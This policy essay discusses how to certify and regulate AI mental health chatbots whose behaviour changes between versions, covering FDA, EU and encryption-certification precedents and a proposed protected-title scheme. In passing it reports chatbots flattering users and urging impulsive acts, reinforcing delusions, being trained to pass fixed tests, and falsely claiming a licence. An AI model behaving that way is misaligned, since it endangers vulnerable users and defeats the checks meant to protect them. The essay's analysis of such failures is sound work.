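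Outsiders can seldom confirm that the version on sale is the one that was tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that supply models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to check that they were using the model described in the safety report. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had evaluated, and some of its figures came from other versions. These findings depend on one researcher's reading of public documents, with a colleague checking the evidence. The obstacle is not mainly technical. Replicate, a company that runs models for others, labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from its contents. Anyone who records the hash during a test can later check whether the version has changed.

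### Changes under an unchanged name

The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five earlier major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the previous May. The new update, which reached all users on 25 April, made the model flatter them, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable replies. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

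The update had passed OpenAI's own checks with generally good test results, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. Retesting after every update therefore protects people only from the faults that the tests cover. According to the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, the flattery never appeared in the API, so a certifier who tested ChatGPT through the API would have missed it, while a therapy app built on the API would presumably not have been affected.

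Kirgis and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction. They compared simulated conversations from August and October 2025 in which an AI model played a user with delusional, manic or conspiratorial ideas. Both sets used the same 14 opening messages and the same API name for ChatGPT-5. In August, ChatGPT-5's replies showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. A tool built on that API might have failed a safety test in August and passed it two months later.

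The researchers overstate the problem when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a product can change this much the next day. ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates, and a test revealed the change in ChatGPT-5. The API name also ended in "latest", so OpenAI had given notice that the model behind it could change.

Makers can often request a dated or fixed version of a model instead, but two studies from 2026 suggest that this may not be enough. One of them, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, ran the same test on a dated GPT-4o model in May and June, measuring how strongly the model, acting as a judge, shaped the preferences of other AI agents. The effect was strong in May and exactly zero in all eight June runs, which the study attributes to a silent update. A fault in the set-up could also explain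 the zeros, although the researchers checked that the method and the model's name had not changed.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's answers had shifted, even though Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The study concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because users can't freeze the systems the supplier runs the model on.

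When a company openly replaces a model, some properties may improve while others get worse. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations with three OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5-mini. Empathy scores hardly differed. The score for detecting crises rose from 8.41 to 9.20 out of 10, but the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, and from 9.68 to 7.64 in the script about panic attacks. An AI model did the grading, on a platform that assesses chatbots, so the exact scores deserve some caution. A certifier who had approved a tool for its careful advice might have to withdraw approval from a newer version, even if it was better at detecting crises.

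Vague names also cause trouble in research. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticised a review of language models in mental health care for pooling studies of "GPT-4", a name that covered several versions over the period. On one task, identifying prime numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. An advertisement citing a study of "GPT-4" may therefore rely on results from a version that its product has never used. Zhang asks researchers to report the version and testing date, which would be a sensible minimum for a certificate too.

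Users also react to updates. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) linked 210,840 reviews of Character AI to the app version in use at the time and found that ratings rose and fell from one release to the next. However, reviews measure satisfaction, so they may not reveal a problem with an update. The users who first tried OpenAI's flattering update mostly seemed to like it.

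### How long a test result might last

A software certification can become unreliable within a year even if each update carries only a small risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each monthly update has a 5% chance of breaking a property that the certifier tested, such as responding properly to suicidal messages, and that these chances are independent. The probability that the property survives all twelve updates is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

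Nobody has measured the 5%, and a careful maker's figure may be much lower. At 1%, the property would have about an 89% chance of lasting the year. The monthly chances may also not be independent, because a maker that breaks something in March may be careless again in April, or may learn from the mistake and add a test that prevents another.

If the maker tests every update before release and holds back nine out of ten of those that would break the property, the risk per update falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that the property lasts the year rises to about 94%. A certifier who came back only once a year might find the remaining faults up to twelve months late.

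### Discipline, suspension and the spread of errors

A disciplinary penalty stays with a psychologist when she changes jobs. If an Australian tribunal cancels her registration, she can't return under a new identity. A certifier can't discipline a software version, only act against the company behind it. The company can withdraw a faulty version, release another the next day and truthfully say that the faulty one no longer exists. The new version may fix the fault, or the company may only have trained the chatbot to handle the exact sentence in the complaint. A certifier would therefore have to keep a record for each company, across all its versions and product names.

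It may also be unclear which company to blame. When a psychologist gives bad advice, her disciplinary council knows whose conduct to examine. If Calma starts encouraging a patient to stop his medication, the cause might be the supplier's retraining, the firm's new instructions or the clinic's settings, and each business may hold only part of the evidence.

A company can sometimes suspend software faster than a board can stop a person. OpenAI replaced the flattering version within days, while an Australian podiatrist kept working for 18 months after his suspension. But OpenAI had a sound earlier version to restore. If a tool has no such version, all its users would lose it at once, some in the middle of a crisis. Users can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands protested, according to Keeman and Keeman, and some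 described it as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. A certifier who suspends such a tool would need to arrange other help for its users, much as a clinic does when a psychologist loses her registration.

A psychologist with a bad habit can harm only her own clients, perhaps 40 at a time, but a fault in a software version can reach all its users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the April 2025 update. If one user in 10,000 was vulnerable to a harmful reply (another invented figure), that would be 50,000 people. Psychologists also make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion can expose an error. Two apps built on the same model may share its faults, so comparing their answers may not.

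Corrections spread just as widely. No board could correct a habit in all of a country's psychologists over a weekend.

### What is easier to check in software

Belgium and Australia do not retest psychologists when they renew their registration, so registration is weaker evidence of current competence than it may seem. A psychologist who qualified in 1995 may have last been assessed more than 30 years ago, whereas a chatbot's maker can repeat its whole assessment within a day.

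Researchers have begun to automate such tests. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used AI models to question each chatbot, across 30 combinations of a user's vulnerability and purpose, and to judge the replies. A board could not send 30 simulated patients to every psychologist each month. Newer versions generally showed less concerning behaviour than older ones from the same family, with xAI's Grok as the main exception, so a certifier shouldn't assume that updates usually make a tool worse.

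To decide which updates need attention, a certifier could use the simple measure in *RADE* (2026). It gives two consecutive versions the same set of requests and records the kind of outcome each produces, such as answering, declining or referring the user to a human. Drift is the proportion of requests on which the two differ:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t gives for it. If the kind of outcome differs between versions for 40 of 1,000 test messages, D is 4%. The certifier can read those 40 to check whether the changes are failures, since the new version may have handled all of them better. D doesn't detect changes in content when the kind of outcome stays the same, such as an answer that now recommends the wrong dose.

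Some differences between versions are only noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time in their tests. A 4% difference between versions might therefore be noise, so the certifier has to ask each version the same questions many times. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated each prompt 20 or 30 times to measure this noise.

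A company can keep a log of every conversation, while a psychologist's sessions usually leave only her own notes. After a complaint, an inspector could read exactly what the chatbot wrote and search for similar replies to other users. But this would reduce users' privacy, and people who know that a stranger may read their conversations may say less about what troubles them. Inspectors would therefore need users' consent or reliable ways to remove identifying details.

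Independent testers also need permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so. They propose legal protection for tests done in good faith for auditing, governance or academic research.

### How existing systems tie approval to versions

A device maker can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes together with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which Congress gave a legal basis in 2022. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will test them and what counts as a pass, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without a new application. The changes must be specific and testable,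 and the device must keep its intended use.

The FDA gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The software's change plan lets the maker speed up detection as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. If retraining makes the software 20% faster and equally accurate, the maker only has to document the change. Using the software with a different dose of the imaging drug requires a new application because the plan doesn't mention it. A plan applies only to the device version the FDA authorised it with, and changing the plan generally requires another application.

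A plan covers changes that the maker intends, so it doesn't easily cover an unexpected update from the model's supplier. The August 2026 discussion paper asks how makers should detect and assess such updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from recording a change in the maker's own quality system to asking for the FDA's permission first. Suppliers might also voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates.

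The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers, welcomes this because a trial before sale tests only one version. Lenz notes that current rules require new checks when a maker changes the design, but a generative tool's performance may drift without any distinct change. She adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make such trades in the past.

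Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to its intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties. A clinic that heavily altered a high-risk tool could therefore become responsible for it as if the clinic had built it.

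It is hard to know which changes to a certified tool require a new certification. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on this, but in June the Brussels think tank CERRE reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that they were still in preparation. Abraham and Bucknall complain that the rules mostly lack thresholds for a change in behaviour. There is some time to write these thresholds, because the EU has agreed to the Commission's proposed postponement. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the final dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

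**Validation of encryption in the United States.** Computer security has the strictest link between approval and version. FIPS 140-3 is the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST, the US standards agency, issues a certificate jointly with Canada's cyber security agency. Corsec's *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3* warns that the certificate covers a specific module and configuration, not later versions of the product. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* matches each certificate to the exact software version in use, not to the product family. When federal agencies use unvalidated encryption, NIST treats the data as unprotected.

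Certifying an exact version takes time. One Intel module waited 250 days for its review to begin and spent at least 341 days in the process, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. That module may not be typical, and according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the delay may lie with NIST, the laboratory or the vendor. But when a vendor fixes a security flaw, customers may have to choose between a validated version with the flaw and a safer one without a certificate.

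Certificates can also become outdated, as when NIST's timetable moved those under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a "Historical" list after 21 September 2026. AMP's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration* explains that this affects the choice of modules for new systems but doesn't automatically make existing modules unusable. A similar status for chatbots would let a clinic finish treating current patients with an older version while no longer offering it to new ones.

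Psychologists have long had to ask which edition of a test a review covers and how old the test's norms are. Norms are the results from a sample of people with which the test compares each new score. They can go out of date even if the test stays the same. For example, IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, so a psychologist who compared a child with children of 30 years earlier would overestimate her intelligence.

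The Dutch psychologists' committee on testing, COTAN (2022), sets a time limit after which a test's norms count as outdated. It also rates the test's manual, with extra questions for computer-based tests. The European federation of psychologists' associations has a similar review model. According to *Theoretical and Practical Advances in Computer-based Educational Measurement*, the federation began work on it in 1989, drawing heavily on British and Dutch criteria, and revised it in 2013. Belgium's federation of psychologists offers a quicker check for Flemish users. Briers, Joris and colleagues (2020), who describe it in *TQ-Scan beoordelingssysteem voor de kwaliteit van tests*, say that it should not replace the fuller reviews.

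These reviews mostly advise buyers and do not decide whether a publisher may sell a test. They suit questionnaires and scoring software that stay the same for years better than they suit a chatbot that writes new replies. A time limit still applies to a chatbot, because one that never changed would slowly become unsafe as helplines closed, treatment guidelines were revised and teenagers found new words for self-harm.

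### Which system suits a conversational tool?

The FDA's change plan is the best starting point, because it is designed for products that change and sets the tests in advance. For Calma, the certifier and the firm would agree on a set of simulated conversations about suicide, eating disorders, psychosis and medication, with a pass mark for each. Before every release, the firm would run them on the complete product, accessed the way patients access it. The firm would need a new review to treat a new group of patients or add a new function.

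Requiring a new certificate for every version, as FIPS 140-3 does, would be too slow. If a review took 341 days and the firm released an update every month, patients would have stopped using each version by the time the certifier approved it. But the certificate should identify the exact version, and the firm should record every later version that passed. Patients could then check whether the version on their phone was one of these.

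The plan would also have to cover the supplier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies that build on a model treat its updates like updates to any other software component, with automatic checks that block each one until it meets set standards. This works only if the supplier lets Calma's maker keep using the old model in the meantime, so the contract would need to guarantee that, along with notice of any change.

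Some changes need less than a full retest. Abraham and Bucknall suggest a full evaluation when a system's abilities or refusals shift markedly, updated documents when its behaviour drifts beyond a set limit, and a public log entry when someone changes a part such as a filter or the instructions. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and in mental health a log entry seems too weak a response to a change in a crisis filter, given how much the safety layer changed the results in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. A change to that filter should trigger the full set of crisis tests.

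A maker may train its chatbot to pass a fixed set of tests without making it safer. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. An expiry date would also help, because somebody would have to reconsider the tests themselves. OpenAI's checks in April 2025 had no test for flattery, so repeating them every night would not have found the fault.

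A small firm may find all this hard to afford. It may be tempted to keep one certified version for as long as possible, and patients would then miss improvements. In Keeman and Keeman's script about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for detecting the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Keeping a tool on GPT-4o because that version was certified would have preserved a known result, but the chatbot would have been slower to detect that a child was in danger.

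## Would a protected title for AI tools stop misleading marketing?

A protected title would probably stop most established companies from calling an untested chatbot "safety-certified", because a competitor or regulator could quickly check the claim against a register. It would do much less to stop a chatbot from claiming a licence it doesn't have during a conversation, and almost nothing to stop a company from selling an untested app as a "companion". Buyers would also need a reason to trust the test behind the title, which certifiers of websites and health apps have often failed to provide.

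### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

Most American reformers want the law to decide which AI tools may do clinical work, not only which may use a protected title. Bressman and colleagues, who asked in November 2025 whether it was time to license clinical AI, think the FDA's device rules suit a tool with one maker and one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative product may combine one company's model with another's adjustments and a third's plug-ins, and it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

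Penn LDI describes a licence for AI tools that would follow the stages of a clinician's career. A tool would first pass "AI national board examinations", then work under supervision in accredited "implementation centers", as doctors do in residency. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each health system would decide which of those functions to allow, and the tool would retake updated tests every year. The FDA could keep the first assessment, so developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states, while state medical boards handled discipline.

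In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same issue, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called this "a clever thought experiment" and welcomed its flexibility. They asked who would be liable for the tool's errors, and whether boards could acquire enough expertise in AI. Bressman and colleagues partly answer the first question by making the supervising clinician and institution liable for restricted or high-risk uses, and the developer liable for more autonomous ones. Someone who talks to an app alone at home has no supervising clinician, so the developer would presumably carry most of the liability there. The question about expertise is harder to answer. Most of California's licensing boards expected to enforce the state's ban on AI impostors at little extra cost, which suggests they may not have been planning to hire software testers.

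Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that a tool would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exam. Clinicians would then review its cases during a supervised period. The licence would cover a defined scope in a particular setting and last one or two years. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, and its certificates would bind the states.

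The human median is a sensible benchmark for medical knowledge, but an exam is a poor test of whether a chatbot will notice, forty messages into a conversation about work, that the user has started talking about dying. The supervised period might show this if the reviewers read whole conversations. Bergman also warns hospitals not to rely on a vendor's performance reports, citing a sepsis prediction tool whose good reports didn't guarantee good results for a particular hospital's patients.

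Some in the industry also support this approach. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports that Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard consider today's device frameworks "ill equipped" for generative AI in clinical practice. They propose supervised practice and regular assessments instead. Google could expect to be among the companies assessed, so it may want a single predictable procedure as well as patient safety.

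Two model bills for American states would license the company that runs the AI. *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), from the free-market think tank Cicero Institute, would give new applicants a two-year trial licence under state supervision and guarantee a decision within 90 days of a complete application. It would also penalise companies that misrepresent what their AI can do. The *Clinical AI Services Act* is a similar draft from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of state legislators and businesses, which has posted it for discussion but not adopted it. The draft includes a licence class for "non-diagnostic therapy, coaching, or monitoring", which would suit many mental health chatbots.

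Yet many of those chatbots wouldn't need a licence. The ALEC draft exempts AI that only suggests options to a user with a chronic or non-critical condition and leaves the decision to the user. A chatbot that recommends breathing exercises for mild anxiety would probably be exempt. Its maker could still apply for a licence to charge for the service separately, so for these tools the licence would work much like a voluntary certificate.

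Both bills also require two-thirds of a board to approve any rule that restricts what licensed AI may do. This is meant to stop doctors and other professions from shutting out a competitor, a danger Friedman would have recognised. But the requirement would also make it harder to tighten a test that proved too easy.

A protected title would be less restrictive than any of these licences. A tool that had not passed the check could stay on sale, just as an unregistered counsellor can keep practising in Australia, but its maker couldn't use the reserved words.

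### The FDA's two axes

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper has two main parts, a way to rank risk and a way to test devices. The FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers to adopt them.

The first axis measures how independently the software acts. At the lowest level it only gives information. At the next it directs the user towards an action, and above that it acts itself, either under a clinician's supervision or, at the highest level, alone. The second axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe, and risk rises along both axes.

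In the agency's examples listed by Innolitics, software that suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while software that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, though both only give information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. By the same logic, a chatbot's tips on sleep would rank low, and its advice to stop taking an antidepressant would rank high even if it could not prescribe anything.

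According to the paper, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, and the FDA would judge whole conversations because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the user what to do. The paper adds that tools for patients may rank higher than tools for clinicians, because patients often can't check the answer. A company could therefore lose the benefit of a cautious label if its chatbot behaved less cautiously.

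The second part is an examination modelled on how medicine assesses doctors, which the FDA calls a "competency-based approach" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The finished product would first be tested on large sets of conversations covering up to ten abilities, including recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted task when a user tries to manipulate it, and admitting uncertainty. Sending everyone to hospital or sending nobody would count as a failure.

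The maker's later, more realistic checks could include conversations with trained actors or a prospective trial. Actors seem especially useful for testing a therapy chatbot because they could return over several weeks and mention a danger sign only once, which a set of single questions can't reproduce.

Covington notes that the paper doesn't say which kinds of generative AI count as devices, how much evidence each position on the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. The first gap matters most for misleading marketing, because the exam would not apply to a chatbot that its maker keeps in the wellness category. Guidance may also be years away, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance followed several years later.

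### Comments on the FDA's approach

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejects the word "competency" and supports the two axes, but wants objective criteria for placing products on them. It fears that sharp category lines would lead makers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". Makers have already done this with the line between wellness products and devices.

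The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It would judge risk by whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it and by how urgent the situation is. That test is fair, and a therapy chatbot that people use alone at night would count as risky under it.

Lenz doubts that the framework is very new. The two axes resemble ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. She thinks the new terms for testing may cause confusion, and that the paper should first have explained how makers should set pass marks for software whose answers vary. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, which states normally regulate.

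Health care providers are more worried about blame. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, since they are best placed to evaluate them. This rule would shift costs away from providers, but it is still the better one for chatbots that people download without seeing a clinician.

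Others would rely on existing device law. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, considers the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants the agency to update its procedures. The Consumer Technology Association asks for guidance specific to generative AI, but prefers partnerships between the agency, developers and health care organisations to burdensome mandates. Voluntary marks such as the APA Labs badge fit that preference.

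Device law is limited as a check on marketing because companies can stay outside its scope. A lawyer at Honigman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". In the same article, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, asked for more oversight of companions and chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. A rule that restricts certain words can't meet that demand, because it only covers companies that use them.

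Even specialists disagree about what to call these products. Innolitics cites UpDoc's patient follow-up tool as a language-model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025, but the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device. The department may classify the tool differently, since Innolitics describes it as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. A law that reserves a word for AI tools would need a definition that settles such cases in advance.

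### How earlier marks have fared

TRUSTe's privacy seal was supposed to show which websites treated visitors' data properly. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, checked certified sites against independent safety ratings and found that they were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman argued that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and that TRUSTe's standards were too lax to keep them out. He did not find the same problem with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau.

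Edelman's result implies that visitors who preferred sites with the seal would, on average, have chosen worse ones, though it doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. The FTC's 2014 case against TRUSTe, for skipping yearly checks it had promised, later showed that some seals were also based on old information.

Public accreditation of health apps also has a mixed record. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) ran a library of apps that it had reviewed for safety. Kit Huckvale and colleagues tested 79 of them for *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* (2015). Of the 35 that sent identifying information over the internet, 23 did so without encryption. That year, Simon Leigh and Steve Flatt found that only four of the library's 14 apps for depression and anxiety offered evidence from patients' own reports, and only two of those four used validated measures.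 The NHS closed the library that autumn. In the United States, the certifier Happtique suspended its programme in 2013 after an outside developer found security flaws in apps it had just approved.

Huckvale's team and the developer in the Happtique case found the security faults by running their own tests on the apps. A scheme that publishes its tests and lets others repeat them would probably find such faults sooner.

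Germany's directory of reimbursable health apps is more demanding. Since 2020, the country's medical device regulator has listed apps that doctors can prescribe and public health insurers must pay for. Makers must show a benefit to patients, usually in a comparative study, and report significant changes to the app. An app can be listed provisionally while its maker collects the evidence, and the regulator has removed several whose makers failed to produce it. Insurers complain that they pay for unproven apps in the meantime. Still, patients can see in the directory whether a listing is provisional, information that few private seals provide.

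The directory works partly because app makers need a listing to get money from insurers, which gives them a reason to run trials they might otherwise avoid. A reserved term alone offers a smaller reward, and some companies would decide that "clinically validated" wasn't worth the cost of a trial.

The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning its procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. Certification bodies aren't allowed to let a company put the certification mark on a product, since the certification doesn't involve testing the product. But an app maker can truthfully write "ISO 42001 certified" on its website, and customers may well think that this describes the chatbot. The APA Labs badge does apply to a product, as does certification under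 AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that includes repeated technical tests of the agent. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" can't tell whether it refers to the product or to the company's procedures.

The "organic" label on food is a closer precedent, because it is a protected title for products. American producers may generally use it only if an accredited certifier has approved their operation. Fraud still happens. In 2019 a Missouri farmer received a ten-year prison sentence for a scheme involving more than $140 million in grain sales, most of it falsely labelled. Other producers use "natural", a much looser term, and many shoppers don't know the difference.

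### A minimal scheme

The following scheme uses the lightest controls that seem likely to work. It leaves out licences to practise and does not ban any tool.

1. **Reserved words.** The law reserves two phrases, "safety-certified" and "clinically validated", and their close variants, for mental health and assessment tools that have passed the matching check. It leaves "clinical" alone, because clinics and honest software makers need the word every day.
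2. **The standard.** A public body sets a standard for each phrase. For "safety-certified", the finished product must pass simulated conversations about suicide, psychosis, eating disorders and medication. For "clinically validated", the maker must show a benefit in a randomised trial of this product, with people like its intended users. An assessment tool must instead show its error rates against careful interviews or another suitable measure.
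3. **The tester.** The public body assigns an accredited laboratory and pays it from a common pool of fees. Companies can't choose a lenient one.
4. **The register.** A public page lists the company, the exact version, the permitted use and age group, the test date, and the results for each subject. It also shows failed attempts.
5. **Expiry.** The entry lapses after a year, or earlier if the company changes the tool in a way that its approved change plan doesn't cover. Changes by the model's supplier count.
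6. **Complaints.** Anyone can complain. The public body can suspend an entry while it investigates, and its record follows the company from one product name to the next.
7. **Penalties.** A company that uses a reserved phrase without a current entry pays a fine based on its revenue. The public body doesn't have to prove intent, and the rule covers what the chatbot writes as well as its advertising.

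Two phrases are necessary because a tool can be safe but useless, or helpful on average but dangerous in a crisis, and readers could not tell these cases apart from a single word such as "approved".

Reserving the second phrase, "clinically validated", creates a legal problem in the United States. A company that has a good trial but has not applied to the register might be truthful in using the phrase, and American courts protect truthful advertising. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that Illinois could not stop a lawyer from stating accurately that a private board had certified him as a trial specialist. But in 2004 a federal appeals court upheld California's restriction on doctors' use of "board certified". The scheme would have a better chance in court if companies remained free to describe their evidence. A company could then state without permission that "in a trial with 210 adults, users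 improved more than people on a waiting list", which is more informative to a buyer than the reserved phrase.

The cost of qualifying for a protected title may keep out small companies. Fees could rise with revenue, but randomised trials would still be expensive, and richer companies could afford the title for weaker products. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting several small companies share a comparison group.

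### What a pass would tell a buyer

Suppose that 20% of the tools on the market are sound, and that the check passes 90% of sound tools and 10% of unsound ones. Of 1,000 tools, 200 are sound and 180 of those pass. The other 800 are unsound, and 80 of them pass. The register therefore lists 260 tools, of which 180, or about 69%, are sound:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

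A buyer who picked at random from the whole market would get a sound tool one time in five, so choosing a listed tool more than triples the chance of getting a sound one. Unlisted tools are much less likely to be sound than the market as a whole, since only 20 of the 740 are. But nearly a third of the listed tools are unsound, even though the check judges nine out of ten tools correctly. A school that bought a listed tool and then cut its counsellors' hours could do harm.

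Retakes make this worse. If every company can try three times and the results are independent, an unsound tool has a 27% chance of passing at least once. Nearly all the sound tools pass, but so do about 217 unsound ones, and the share of sound tools on the register falls to about 48%. This is the reason to show failed attempts and to use new questions in retests.

The share also depends on which tools apply. If all the unsound tools apply but only half of the sound ones do, perhaps because small, careful firms can't afford the fee, it falls to about 53% even without retakes. Edelman's finding about TRUSTe is an extreme case of the same effect.

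Making the check stricter helps more than making it more generous. If it passed only 2.5% of unsound tools, 90% of the listed tools would be sound. Testers could move towards that by adding longer conversations and secret questions, though a few more good tools would fail. All these percentages are hypothetical, and nobody knows what proportion of mental health tools is sound. Regulators could test the check by secretly submitting deliberately flawed tools and publishing how many passed.

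### Three kinds of claim and four cases

The scheme works best for approval claims. To decide whether a tool is "safety-certified", the public body only has to check a list, as it does for the title of psychologist, and no longer has to prove what the phrase led customers to believe. The scheme does less for evidence claims, because a company can switch from "clinically validated" to a looser phrase such as "science-backed", which stays under general consumer law. It adds almost nothing for identity claims, so lawmakers would still need a rule like California's AB 489 against posing as a licensed human. Listed tools should have to state clearly that no clinician is answering, because the new title might otherwise lead people to think one is.

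The first case is a firm that advertises an untested app as "clinically validated to reduce anxiety". Today a consumer agency would have to ask for the firm's evidence and perhaps argue about its quality. Under the scheme, the agency would only have to confirm that the app isn't on the register before issuing a fine. App stores could also refuse any listing that uses a reserved phrase without a register number. That would reach foreign firms, which a national regulator may struggle to fine. A fraudster could copy another product's number, much as the false psychologist in New South Wales invented one, so the store would have to check that the number matches the product's name.

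The second case is a "therapist" character that a user creates on a role-play site. The user has written no advertisement and probably never uses a reserved phrase, so the scheme wouldn't cover the character unless the chatbot itself wrote such a phrase, for example that it was "safety-certified". A false claim to be a licensed psychologist is much more likely, and the identity rule is needed to cover that. Only the site's owner could remove all such characters, so the duty should fall on the owner.

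In the third case, a company fails the check and relabels its chatbot a "companion" or "coach". This would be legal, as it was for the French practitioners who changed their door plates. Honest relabelling has some value because buyers no longer see a false promise. But if the conversations stay the same, a user in crisis faces the same danger, and people may still use a "companion" for the purpose its maker no longer mentions. Lawmakers could require every chatbot that discusses users' mental health to display whether it is on the register. American dietary supplements have carried a comparable notice since the 1990s, stating that the FDA has not evaluated their claims, and they still sell very well. Another solution is in the ALEC draft, which defines a clinical AI service partly by how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Such a definition would restrict the activity itself, and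 it is difficult to decide which conversations count as therapy.

The fourth case is a listed tool whose model changes. If the company planned the change, it runs the agreed tests, adds the new version to the register and keeps the phrase. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the company may unknowingly go on advertising a result that no longer holds. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect such changes. Running the crisis conversations every night would be a reasonable condition of listing, and a company that had done so should be able to use that as a defence against a fine.

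Old advertisements are harder to correct, because the title may still appear in screenshots, reviews and clinic leaflets after a tool's register entry lapses. The scheme could require companies to show the title only as a live link to the register, so that users who tap it see the current status of the version on their phone. Printed leaflets would need an expiry date.
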